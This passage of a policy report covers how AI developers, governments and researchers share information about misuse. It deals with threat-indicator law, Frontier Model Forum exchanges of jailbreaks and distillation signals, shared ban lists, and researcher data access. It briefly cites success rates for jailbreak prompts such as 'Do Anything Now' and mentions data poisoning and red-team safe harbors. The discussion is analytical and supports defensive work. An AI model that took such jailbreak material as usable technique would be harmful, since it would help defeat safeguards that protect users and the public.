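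The other hospitals can't check from the entry whether the user was really a thief, but mistakes about web addresses usually do much less damage than mistakes about people. If he was the security trainer, a few hundred hospitals would block a practice page their staff were never going to visit. The trainer's own drill might fail, but nobody would lose an account or get a visit from the police.

Speed matters more than completeness when sharing threat information. In a 2020 study of phishing, or tricking people into giving away passwords, Oest and colleagues found that the average campaign lasted 21 hours from its start to its last victim. An AI developer may have a head start, because a thief who uses its model to make a fake login page does so before sending the emails. But the developer knows the page's address only if the thief mentions it or has the model put the page online.

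### What US law protects

An American company that shares an indicator might worry that a customer will sue it for revealing private data, or that a regulator will use what it shared against it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 addresses both worries. It protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share indicators with the federal government or each other, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). It also exempts the indicators from public-records requests and preserves legal privilege, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*. Because the Act overrides other laws, a developer could share an indicator from a customer's conversation without needing an exception in the Stored Communications Act.

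Before sharing, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. The developer would have to remove the six employees' names but could keep the email address the thief sent his messages from.

The Act covers only part of a misuse log. It defines a cybersecurity threat as something that could harm a computer system or the information on it, and excludes actions that only break a consumer service's terms. The false login page qualifies because it tricks staff into giving away access to a system. The Yemeni group's rocket software and the Russian operators' reports about their think tank probably don't, because neither involved an attack on a computer. It's debatable whether jailbreak prompts qualify. They defeat a model's safeguards, but getting a model to explain how to make a poison doesn't necessarily give anyone access to a system.

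The Act may also be about to lapse. Its original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since kept reviving it for a few months at a time. The current extension ends on 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). A bill introduced in the House of Representatives on 8 December would extend it again as part of a package to fund the government until 19 March (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*), but it still has to pass both chambers.

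Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the Act, is the main opponent of a long renewal. He has few objections to sharing indicators, but he wants to add a rule that stops officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Democrats take control of the Senate in January, and Maggie Hassan, who is expected to lead the committee then, has co-sponsored a ten-year extension. Thirty-five industry groups are also pressing Congress to renew the protections, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*.

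The lapses have been a rough test of how much the law matters. Experts had warned that sharing would stop when the Act first expired, and FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that some companies said they would continue while others would not say. A year later Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call he had not seen "too much change". He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. His members had already committed to sharing, so they may be unusually willing to continue without legal protection. AI developers are closer to the organisations that have yet to start.

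### How well the exchanges work

Legal protection hasn't been enough to keep organisations sharing. The Department of Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs a free federal feed called Automated Indicator Sharing. The 2015 Act was in force throughout 2020 to 2022, but in September 2024 the department's inspector general reported that the number of indicators shared through the feed had fallen by 93% between those years, and that participation was at its lowest since 2017. A key federal agency had stopped contributing because of security concerns, and CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors.

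The feed had quality problems even when it was growing. In 2020 the inspector general found that its indicators often lacked the background recipients needed to act on them. A hospital can't tell from an IP address alone whether the danger is a false login page or a machine that sends spam, or whether blocking the address would also cut off a supplier.

Organisations also have a reason to take more than they give. Suppose an exchange has six members, and each entry costs its contributor $500 in staff time and saves each of the other five $200. If all six contribute one entry, each spends $500 and saves $1,000, for a gain of $500. A member that contributes nothing still saves $1,000, so it does better by holding back. If all six hold back, nobody gains. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn reached a similar conclusion in a 2003 economic model. Firms that shared could get the same security for less money,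 but they would free-ride unless rewarded for contributing.

Exchanges try to prevent free-riding with fees, minimum contributions and trust among people who meet regularly. Free-riding is easier to spot when only a few companies take part, which should help AI developers. But a company that shares nothing can say it found nothing, and the others can't inspect its logs to check.

Shared indicators often arrive late. Griffioen and colleagues studied 24 free feeds in 2020 and found that most indicators had been active for at least 20 days before a feed listed them. In the same year, Bouwman and colleagues compared two leading paid services and found that when both listed an indicator, one did so about a month after the other on average. Both delays are far longer than the average phishing campaign, which lasts 21 hours, although attackers keep some servers and malicious files in use for much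 longer.

The two paid services also had little in common. Even for 22 attacker groups that both tracked, only about 2.5% to 4% of one service's indicators appeared in the other's. This suggests that each company sees a small part of what attackers do, which makes sharing more valuable. A hospital that subscribed to both would probably still miss a lot.

None of these studies measured how many attacks sharing prevented. That is hard to measure, because a hospital that blocks a phishing page never learns whether its staff would have typed in their passwords. The evidence supports sharing indicators quickly, with an explanation and an expiry date, much more strongly than it supports building a large feed and expecting companies to fill it.

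### What AI developers have agreed to share

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is a non-profit organisation that leading AI developers founded in 2023. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 all of its members signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information, described in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement is narrow and focuses on risks to national security and public safety, such as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks.

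| Category | The Forum's examples | Would the payroll fraud fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks, and data poisoning (planting harmful material in the data a model learns from) | Only if the thief found a new way past the safeguards |
| Threats | Possible attackers, their methods, and indicators | Probably not, because the category covers attempts to break into models or manipulate them |
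| Capabilities of concern | A model's ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks, or to act on its own | No, since copying a login page is nothing new |

A person who uses a model to rob a hospital, without attacking the model itself, therefore falls largely outside the agreement. So do most influence operations and ordinary scams. Developers do exchange some information about such cases, though the agreement doesn't commit anyone to do so. For example, OpenAI tipped off Anthropic about political posts in Kenya, and the Forum has experimented with briefing members on OpenAI's threat reports.

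The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members had shared information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks. The Forum had also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, and it planned to try sharing information with AI companies outside its membership.

The Forum gave no figures and described no cases. Outsiders can't tell how many jailbreaks members exchanged, whether all six members contributed, how long warnings took to arrive, or whether any of the material contained users' words. The good reasons for keeping a working jailbreak secret don't apply to the number exchanged. Lantern, the child-safety programme, deals with a subject at least as sensitive, and it publishes counts of signals by type and of the accounts its members acted against.

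The Frontier Model Forum gave more detail about the rules in May. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses for the information members receive, all related to safety or security, including profiling attackers, testing models, and creating artificial training data to fix known safety gaps. The Forum again reported "concrete" improvements at member companies without naming one.

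The same document argues against mixing voluntary sharing with the incident reports that laws such as California's SB 53 require, because companies would share fewer near misses if telling a competitor also created a duty to tell a regulator. The concern is reasonable, and the federal feed's decline shows how fragile voluntary exchanges can be. But the Forum's members would benefit from keeping most warnings among themselves. Regulators could address the concern by requiring totals, such as how many warnings each company sent and received, while leaving the contents private.

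The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, asked Congress in June for help with legal uncertainty. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026) calls for guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law, and on when the public could demand information that companies give the government voluntarily. A footnote adds that guidance on distillation without the original developer's permission would be "especially valuable". Meserole wanted exchanges to favour useful warnings over volume, and thought existing channels would improve faster than new institutions could start work.

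### Did commercial interest move faster?

Distillation threatens the developers' own business. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach, so the accounts were easier to recognise as a group than individually. Anthropic said it was sharing technical indicators with other developers. In April, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exchanging information through the Forum to detect such copying.

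Sharing for public safety started first, since the general agreement was more than a year old by then, but the public can see less of its results. Within about two months of Anthropic's accusation, the public knew which companies were cooperating and what they were trying to stop. The Forum has not described any weapons plot or cyberattack that its members stopped by sharing information.

The companies may have found copying easier to discuss. Publicity about copying helps them because they want the US government to act against Chinese competitors, while publicity about a biological weapons case could help the next attacker. Copying also produces a lot of traffic that looks similar at every company, and a warning about it can leave out information about bystanders because it rarely depends on what anyone wrote about their life.

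This sharing also benefits public safety. Meserole argues that a copied model can gain the original's abilities without its safeguards, and that criminals can use it freely if the copier releases it for download. If he is right, stopping a copy could prevent more misuse than banning many individual accounts, though he doesn't estimate how much more.

Still, the incentives are different. In the earlier example of an exchange with six members, each company gained from the others' entries. Developers gain similarly from warnings about copying, because the same copier may target all of them. But when OpenAI shares the address of a false payroll page with Anthropic, most of the benefit goes to hospitals. Banks share indicators through their ISAC partly because any of them could be the next victim, while AI developers are seldom the victims of fraud committed with their models. Developers therefore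 probably have a stronger commercial reason to share information about copying than about fraud. The Forum could show whether they have actually shared it faster by publishing how many warnings members exchanged in each category, and when.

### Proposals for an AI-ISAC

President Trump's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, called for an official exchange, the AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), led by the Department of Homeland Security. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, called its progress an "ongoing policy dialogue" and did not know when it would be finished, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

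The government has since put more visible effort into software flaws. In June 2026 Trump ordered the creation of a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities and help prioritize fixes. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* notes that participation is voluntary for AI developers. In July the White House announced a group through which developers and providers of essential services share information about flaws found by AI, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). A hospital could learn from this group that its payroll software has a flaw, but probably not that someone is using a chatbot to imitate its login page.

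This may be starting to change. On 12 November, a US AI task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (EconoTimes, 2026). Those reports would come from victims, so they would complement the developers' records. But CISA, the agency with the most experience of this work, has been absent from public discussions of the White House's task force. Experts quoted in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) said that without CISA, the group could struggle to deal with operators of critical infrastructure.

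Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, point out that the Action Plan's AI-ISAC would serve industries that use AI and leave out the companies that develop the most advanced models. They want to include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which isn't a member of the Forum, along with data-centre operators and national security agencies. In their plan, agencies would tell companies about foreign attackers, and companies would report incidents and new methods of attack. They are mainly concerned with sabotage of the models themselves, so they say little about users who commit fraud.

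Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, make the broadest case for a dedicated body. More than 20 experts and officials helped them choose and rank ways to improve AI security. Sharing information about threats and incidents came second for importance, behind only a national strategy to deter attacks on AI, and sixth for cost-effectiveness. The paper, published in July, includes misuse of deployed models among the threats that companies share. It argues that:

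- existing exchanges don't consistently collect AI incidents, remove the sensitive details and pass on the rest;
- a few companies hold most of the relevant knowledge, and have few agreed rules for sharing it;
- models change so fast that a warning may be useless within months;
- the Forum has too few participants and not enough structured, day-to-day sharing.

Three of the paper's twelve authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers. The company has a clearer interest in the paper's proposals for testing and auditing than in this one. The experts' ranking is evidence that informed people consider the problem important, but not that a new organisation would solve it. An official exchange can also lose its contributors, as the federal feed did.

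IT-ISAC, the technology industry's own exchange, argues in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* for extending existing organisations rather than creating a new one, and Meserole took a similar position before Congress. IT-ISAC has an interest in the outcome, since a new body could compete with it for members and attention, but it has the better argument for misuse like the payroll case. The hospitals already belong to the health sector's ISAC or can join it, and their security software can already read STIX. An AI developer could therefore send the address there now, without waiting for the federal government to act.

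A dedicated body makes more sense for information that only other developers can use, such as jailbreaks, signs of copying, or the behaviour of a group that moves from one model to another. It could build on existing technical languages. Gekker and colleagues recommend extending STIX and TAXII to cover attacks on AI systems, which would let the new body send its warnings to existing exchanges.

### Antitrust and trade secrets

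Competitors who exchange information can break antitrust law if they use it to fix prices or divide up customers. Sharing technical warnings is much less risky. In 2014 the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and the 2015 Act added a specific exemption for indicators. But Banerjee and Aarne argue that these protections may not cover information about attacks such as data poisoning, and they want the government to create a clear exemption.

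Competitors face more legal risk when they agree to refuse the same customer than when they only share information. If OpenAI tells Anthropic that an account is stealing passwords and Anthropic then investigates for itself, each company has made its own decision. If each agrees to ban anyone the other bans, the arrangement is closer to a boycott. The risk is greater with distillation because the customer they shut out may also be a competitor, which helps explain why Meserole wants guidance on it. Daniel thinks the 2015 Act's definitions could already cover much of what AI companies need to share, but he wants Congress to add distillation explicitly.

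Trade secrets are a smaller obstacle to sharing indicators than to sharing full records. A false login address reveals nothing about how a model works, but a detailed account of how the developer found the thief might reveal which signals its classifiers use. A competitor can also see from a collection of successful jailbreaks where the developer's safeguards are weak. The Forum's limits on use partly address this by forbidding a member to use a shared jailbreak to improve its sales pitch, for example, but they can't stop engineers who read it from remembering what they learned. Developers can protect themselves better by sharing the attack without explaining how they detected it.

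### Wrong attribution and shared bans

Attackers sometimes try to make others look guilty. The malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics contained false clues pointing to North Korean hackers, and the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. AI developers could also blame the wrong person when attackers use stolen access keys, as the ShinyHunters affiliates did. If a developer named a key's rightful owner as a suspect to five competitors, it would add to the harm the theft had already caused the owner.

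STIX offers a practical way to limit this harm because it records what happened separately from who did it. The developer can share the address of a malicious server immediately and withhold its theory about the culprit until it has better evidence. This works well for blocking attacks, but it doesn't help another developer recognise the same person when he opens a new account, which requires companies to share some information about him.

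A shared ban list would do this most directly, but it would also spread mistakes. If six developers each banned 10,000 people a year for serious misuse and 5% of the bans were wrong, 3,000 innocent people would each lose one service. If every company automatically copied every ban, those people could lose all six. Someone who depends on AI for work could then struggle to earn a living because a reviewer misread one conversation.

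Companies also ban people for different reasons. Anthropic bans users in locations it doesn't support, but a company that does support those locations wouldn't need to ban them for that. So a list would have to record why each person was banned, and a label such as "suspected weapons work" could do serious harm if it leaked.

Hashing the entries wouldn't make the list anonymous. There are at most ten billion ten-digit phone numbers, for example, and an ordinary computer can hash all of them within hours and look for matches. Companies can use more advanced cryptography to compare two lists and learn only which entries they have in common. That protects people who appear on only one list, but it doesn't help someone who was listed by mistake and has accounts with both companies.

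Lantern uses a safer arrangement, in which a signal from another company is a reason to investigate but never a sufficient reason to ban. This also fits antitrust law better, because each company decides for itself. The drawback is that a dangerous user banned by one company can start again at any other where he has not yet done anything wrong. That may be acceptable for a payroll thief, since the new developer can watch the account and act on his first suspicious requests. It is harder to accept for someone trying to make a biological weapon, who may need only one more answer.

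If AI developers share bans, they could learn from American banks. For decades, these banks have reported customers to specialised agencies such as ChexSystems after closing their accounts for fraud or unpaid debts. US consumer-reporting law lets people see their own file and dispute mistakes, and ChexSystems generally removes entries after five years. It is unclear whether that law would cover a list of banned AI users, so developers might have to grant the same rights by contract.

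## What happened when platforms opened their data to researchers?

AI developers and security teams exchange warnings mainly with each other, which doesn't help an outside researcher who doubts what a developer has published about its misuse problem. Search engines and social networks have dealt with such researchers for about twenty years. Some have published raw data, data with details obscured, or the records of banned accounts, and others have given researchers access to tools that the companies could later withdraw. Since October 2025, EU law has also given researchers the right to apply for the largest companies' internal data.

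### AOL publishes its search logs

On 4 August 2006, researchers at AOL, an American internet company, put about 20 million search queries online for anyone to download, covering three months of searches by roughly 650,000 customers. Academics who studied search engines needed realistic data, and AOL's researchers thought they had made it safe by replacing each username with a number. But each person's searches were still grouped under one number, and together they could reveal who that person was.

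Within days of the release, two New York Times reporters identified customer 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia. She had searched for landscapers in Lilburn and several people with the surname Arnold, as well as "numb fingers" and "60 single men". Another customer had repeatedly searched for ways to kill a wife, and nobody could tell from the searches whether that person was planning a murder or doing research for a novel.

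AOL withdrew the file after three days, but people had already copied it. Academics used it for years while arguing about whether they should. AOL's chief technology officer resigned and two employees lost their jobs.

The EU is now trying a more careful approach. In July 2026 it required Google to share anonymised search data with rival search engines and some chatbots (Southern, 2026, *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals*). In May, Talus (2026), who chairs the board of EU privacy regulators, had pointed out that the anonymisation in the draft rules covers only the person who typed the search, and that the GDPR still protects anyone else whose data appears in the search.

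### A researcher passes data on

Facebook used to let outside apps collect data about users and their friends through an API. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University, used it to collect data through a personality quiz that about 270,000 people took. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. Kogan's company broke Facebook's rules by passing data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica.

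Facebook learned of this from a newspaper in December 2015 and asked for the data back. It accepted written assurances that the recipients had deleted everything, and didn't check. The full story came out in March 2018, and Facebook later paid a $5 billion fine to the US Federal Trade Commission over its privacy practices.

Cambridge Analytica is an imperfect precedent for refusing researchers access to data, though companies often cite it. Kogan got the data as an ordinary app developer, and no regulator or university had approved the project for access to restricted data. Checking his credentials might not have helped, since he did work at the University of Cambridge. A secure enclave would have helped much more, because he could have studied the data there without being able to hand over a copy.

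### Facebook blurs the numbers

A month after the scandal broke, two political scientists, Gary King and Nathaniel Persily, announced Social Science One. Facebook would supply data, charitable foundations would pay for the research, and academics would choose the projects. Facebook would have no veto over the findings. The company was supposed to release the main dataset within months but didn't do so until February 2020, largely because it struggled to reconcile the plan with privacy law.

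The Facebook dataset covered about 38 million web links shared on the platform and gave the number of users who had viewed, clicked or shared each one, broken down by country, age and sex. Facebook used differential privacy, adding random noise to these numbers to prevent anyone from working out what a particular person had done.

Suppose the noise typically shifts a count by about 2,000 (an invented figure). That is an error of 0.2% for a link that a million people viewed, but a link that 500 people viewed could easily have a published count of 2,500, or minus 1,500. Averaging cancels much of the noise, and across 10,000 links the typical error in the average falls to about 20. Researchers can therefore study what large groups read, but the noise would hide a fraud against forty hospitals.

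The data answered some important questions. Guess and colleagues (2021) found that Facebook users in the US viewed articles from credible news sources more than seven times as often as articles from low-credibility ones. But a few months after they published, the dataset turned out to have a serious fault.

In August 2021 Facebook released a report on its most-viewed content. Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino in Italy, compared it with the data Facebook had given researchers and found that the numbers didn't match. Facebook admitted that the researchers' data left out about half of its US users, those whose political leanings it couldn't determine. It apologised and promised a corrected version, but some researchers had already spent more than a year working with the faulty data.

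Giglietto found the error only because Facebook had published something else to compare the data with. AI developers rarely publish two independent accounts of the same misuse, so a similar mistake in a blurred misuse log could go unnoticed for much longer. An outsider who could inspect the original records in an enclave would have a better chance of finding it.

### Twitter releases the accounts it banned

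Twitter's archives are the closest precedent for sharing misuse logs, because they contained records of accounts that the company had removed for abuse. In October 2018, Twitter published more than 10 million tweets from 3,841 accounts that it linked to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake political accounts, and 770 that it linked to Iran. By December 2021, it had released 37 datasets, which contained more than 200 million tweets and covered operations from 17 countries.

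Twitter knew that it might have banned some real people by mistake, so in the public files it hashed the names of accounts with fewer than 5,000 followers. It gave the original names only to researchers who signed an agreement. The caution was sensible, given that Twitter announced in early 2019 that 228 accounts it had blamed on Russia more likely belonged to a Venezuelan operation.

Outside researchers used the data to study whether influence operations work, which a company's own investigators often can't see. Eady and colleagues (2023) took the Russian accounts that Twitter had identified and checked which of their posts could have appeared in the feeds of about 1,500 Americans in 2016. They found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in attitudes or votes. AI developers' case reports describe what attackers tried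 to do, so they can make a campaign look more important than a study of its effects would.

Researchers could also publish findings that might embarrass a company's own government. In 2022 Twitter and Meta gave Graphika, an analysis firm, and the Stanford Internet Observatory records of a covert campaign that had promoted pro-Western views in Central Asia and the Middle East. Twitter listed the United States and Britain as the campaign's presumptive countries of origin. After the researchers published their report, the Pentagon ordered a review of its secret online operations.

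Twitter then planned to replace the public archives with the Twitter Moderation Research Consortium, whose approved members would receive data about a wider range of moderation decisions. Twitter invited applications in September 2022. Elon Musk bought the company the next month, most of the staff who ran the programme left or lost their jobs, and the consortium had stalled by January 2023.

An AI developer couldn't simply release conversations the way Twitter released its archives, because most of the tweets had been public before Twitter removed them, whereas nobody outside the developer has seen a chatbot conversation unless the user shared it. Some conversations would also be easier to release than others. Those of the Russian operators who used ChatGPT to write reports to their superior would be suitable because they involve few bystanders, but the ShinyHunters affiliates' sessions would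 be very unsuitable because they contain data stolen from dozens of organisations.

### CrowdTangle and the risk of borrowed tools

Facebook bought CrowdTangle in 2016. The tool showed which public posts on Facebook and Instagram were getting the most reactions, comments and shares, and journalists and researchers used it to follow rumours almost as they spread. In 2020 the New York Times reporter Kevin Roose used it to publish a daily list of the best-performing links on Facebook, most of which often came from right-wing commentators. Facebook's executives objected that reactions are not the same as views. The objection was fair, but the company could have addressed it by adding views to the tool. Instead it broke up the CrowdTangle team in 2021 and closed the tool in August 2024.

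Meta's replacement, the Meta Content Library, includes view counts but excludes most news organisations. X had already ended free access to its API for academics in 2023 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Boutopoulou is also the lead author of a report for a British taskforce on social media data access, which found that researchers still face significant barriers, according to *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (Gardener, 2026).

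Researchers who had downloaded Twitter's archives could keep working after the company lost interest, while those who depended on CrowdTangle had to stop or apply for its replacement. But downloaded copies cannot be recalled, which is why AOL could not undo its mistake. An enclave avoids this problem by keeping the data under the company's control, but researchers can lose access, as they did with CrowdTangle, unless the company is legally obliged to keep the enclave open.

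### A legal right to ask

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to share data with researchers. *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes two routes. Researchers can ask a company directly for data that is already public, or ask a regulator to obtain internal data for them. The detailed rules for the second route took effect on 29 October 2025.

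Suppose a team at a German university wants internal data from a company based in Ireland:

1. The team applies through an EU website. Its members must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, and promise to publish their results free of charge.
2. They specify the data and explain why they need it to study a "systemic risk" in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections, public security or children. They can ask for non-public material such as moderation records, according to Ohme and Seiling (2026), in *Finally, Access*.
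3. The German regulator can give an initial opinion, but the regulator in the country where the company is established makes the decision, as the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency explains. In this case that is Coimisiún na Meán, which has 80 working days.
4. If the Irish regulator approves, it sends the company a "reasoned request" that sets a deadline and specifies how the team will get the data. For sensitive records, this could mean a secure enclave.
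5. The company can ask for changes if it doesn't have the data, or if access would create serious risks to security or confidential information such as trade secrets. Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* also lists mediation and withdrawal among the possible later steps.

Companies therefore don't choose the researchers, which is a big improvement on Social Science One and CrowdTangle. But researchers had filed almost 50 requests by May 2026 and none had obtained access, according to *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026). The Commission met with the companies that month to prepare for the first approvals.

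There were still none by 16 September, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), notes on a talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute. An article from earlier that month describes the campaign group AlgorithmWatch as already using vetted access to investigate Google, but this probably refers to a request that was still pending.

In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe having an application rejected. Their team wanted TikTok data on how paid influencers and live streams had promoted candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. It applied on 28 October 2025, the day the website opened, and received an answer the following February. The application failed five of seven criteria. Although the team's members worked full-time at two Dutch universities, it hadn't proved that they were eligible,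 partly because it had submitted documents in the wrong language. It also hadn't given enough detail about its independence, its data security, the data it wanted or what it would publish.

Researchers who prepared an Article 40 data request to the standards that had won them grants concluded that the request is a legal procedure that needs the university's lawyers and security staff from the start. They accept that strict rules are appropriate for such sensitive data. But a small university may not have these staff, and a team that wants to compare several companies has to apply separately for each one.

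Researchers have also had trouble with the route for public data. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, describes inconsistent forms, stalled requests and poor-quality data in the route's first year. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Chatbots have little public data to share anyway, because people mostly use them in private.

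### Does the right cover chatbots?

The Digital Services Act now covers at least part of one AI developer's services. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, according to its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties.

It is unclear how much of ChatGPT this includes. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Many conversations don't use search. The law also requires a company to assess risks from "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating the chat function as one. If regulators disagree, researchers may struggle to get the conversations that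 matter most for studying misuse.

The subject of the research also affects a team's chances of getting data. The law covers risks to elections and public debate, so an influence operation fits quite well. The payroll fraud is harder to fit, because the thief writes his email with ChatGPT but sends it through another service, and one theft from one hospital is hardly a systemic risk. A team would need to argue that ChatGPT makes such fraud much more common across the EU, but it needs the data to find out whether that is true.

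A research team whose application succeeds could still get access too late. The regulator can take 80 working days, or about sixteen weeks, to decide, and by then OpenAI would have deleted logs that it keeps for only 30 days. Flagged conversations that a developer stores for two years would still be available. Article 40 gives access to data that a company has, but doesn't require the company to keep conversations in case researchers want them.

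### Proposals for AI usage data

In *Grounding AI Policy*, published before ChatGPT's designation, Nicholas (2024) of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil liberties group, described three ways to give researchers access to data. Users could donate their own chats, companies could publish statistics about how people use their products, or researchers could analyse the companies' records directly.

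At that time, Nicholas found no major AI company that had publicly shared chat logs with outside researchers, and among the main chatbots only ChatGPT let users download their conversations. He also warned that a chat's text alone may not show whether a user is a scammer, as with the payroll email.

| Approach | What researchers might learn about the payroll fraud | Main weakness | Progress since 2024 |
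|---|---|---|---|
| Donated chats | How the security trainer prepared his drill, if he agrees | Thieves won't volunteer | Claude and Gemini also let users export chats |
| Published statistics | How many attempts the developer detected | The company decides what to count | Studies of general use; case reports on misuse |
| Direct access | What the thief asked for and whether the model helped | Exposes bystanders and trade secrets | A few assessors inside the companies |

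Companies have made the most progress with statistics, probably because these carry the least risk for them. Anthropic published Clio four months after Nicholas's paper, and in 2025 OpenAI released a study of about 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations that software had sorted by purpose. Studies like this show common uses of chatbots, such as writing or practical advice, but they can miss a lone fraudster grouped with honest users, as Clio can.

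Direct access is the only one of the three that could answer most questions about misuse, but Nicholas was cautious about it. He suggested enclaves, differential privacy, or having the company run researchers' questions on its own data. He also warned that nobody had tested these methods on chat logs and that they might not protect privacy well enough. He proposed trials in which companies could not block findings that hurt their reputation. His proposal still seems right, especially since Social Science One showed that a company can run a question on the wrong data without noticing.

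### What public chat collections allow

Some researchers have collected conversations themselves instead of relying on companies' logs. For WildChat, Zhao and colleagues (2024) offered free access to OpenAI's models through their own website in exchange for users' permission to collect and publish their chats. The first full version contained about a million conversations from more than 200,000 internet addresses. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations with 25 models, collected in a similar way.

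These collections have been very useful for studying jailbreaks. Jiang and colleagues (2024) searched both collections for tricks that real users had tried, sorted the tricks into about 5,700 groups, and used them to test and train models. Nicholas cites WildChat as evidence that a publicly available jailbreak prompt worked 70% of the time. That figure is roughly the rate for the most successful of the seven prompts that Zhao and colleagues examined. The well-known "Do Anything Now" prompt worked only about 16% of the time.

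The users had consented, but they may have revealed more than they realised. The WildChat team ran software to remove personal details before publication, but Mireshghallah and colleagues (2024) still found identifying information throughout the collection, including in about 48% of translation requests and 16% of requests to edit code. They also found detailed accounts of sexual preferences and drug use, which a program that looks for names and phone numbers would miss. Many translation requests presumably contained someone else's letter or document, and the people named in it had not consented.

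WildChat is also a poor sample of serious attackers. It attracted people who wanted a free model without an account, and the website told them that others would read what they wrote. The Yemeni rocket group would have had good reason to avoid it. The collection is good evidence about common tricks and ordinary rule-breaking, and anybody can check a published finding against it.

### Permission to test

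Researchers can also gather evidence by attacking a model themselves, but they may be mistaken for misusers. If a researcher asks a chatbot for forty versions of the payroll email to measure how often it refuses, a classifier could flag her as readily as it would flag the thief, and the developer might ban her.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections for researchers who test models in good faith. A legal safe harbor would commit developers not to sue researchers who followed rules such as reporting flaws responsibly and respecting users' privacy. A technical safe harbor would commit developers not to suspend these researchers' accounts, or at least to give them a fair appeal. An independent body such as a university could decide who qualified, so that a company couldn't exclude its critics.

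In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend a similar protection, but only for researchers and auditors who follow established good practice. They want to prevent people from causing real damage and escaping liability by calling it research.

A safe harbor helps researchers test whether a model can write a convincing fraudulent payroll email. It doesn't show how many thieves ask for one, because researchers see only their own conversations with the model. Their tests would also add some false alarms to the misuse log, unless developers marked them as approved.

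### Assessors inside the companies

In late 2026 two developers gave outsiders internal access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff members access similar to that of its employees. METR is the nonprofit that investigated the break-ins during Anthropic's test runs. Anthropic compared the six to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. It can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

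In mid-November OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Public information doesn't show that any of these assessors read records of users' misuse. Employee-level access wouldn't guarantee it, since Anthropic lets only a small group of its own reviewers read business customers' flagged conversations. METR's earlier investigation concerned transcripts of Anthropic's tests. The assessors could do valuable work on a model's behaviour and a company's safety procedures without reading misuse records.

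Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should check a company's claims against non-public information, and they put deliberate misuse first on their list of four kinds of risk that an audit should cover. The most sensitive material could be shown only to a few people on the company's premises. The board and sometimes regulators could get a full report, and the public a redacted one. They also want rules to stop companies from choosing auditors they expect to be lenient.

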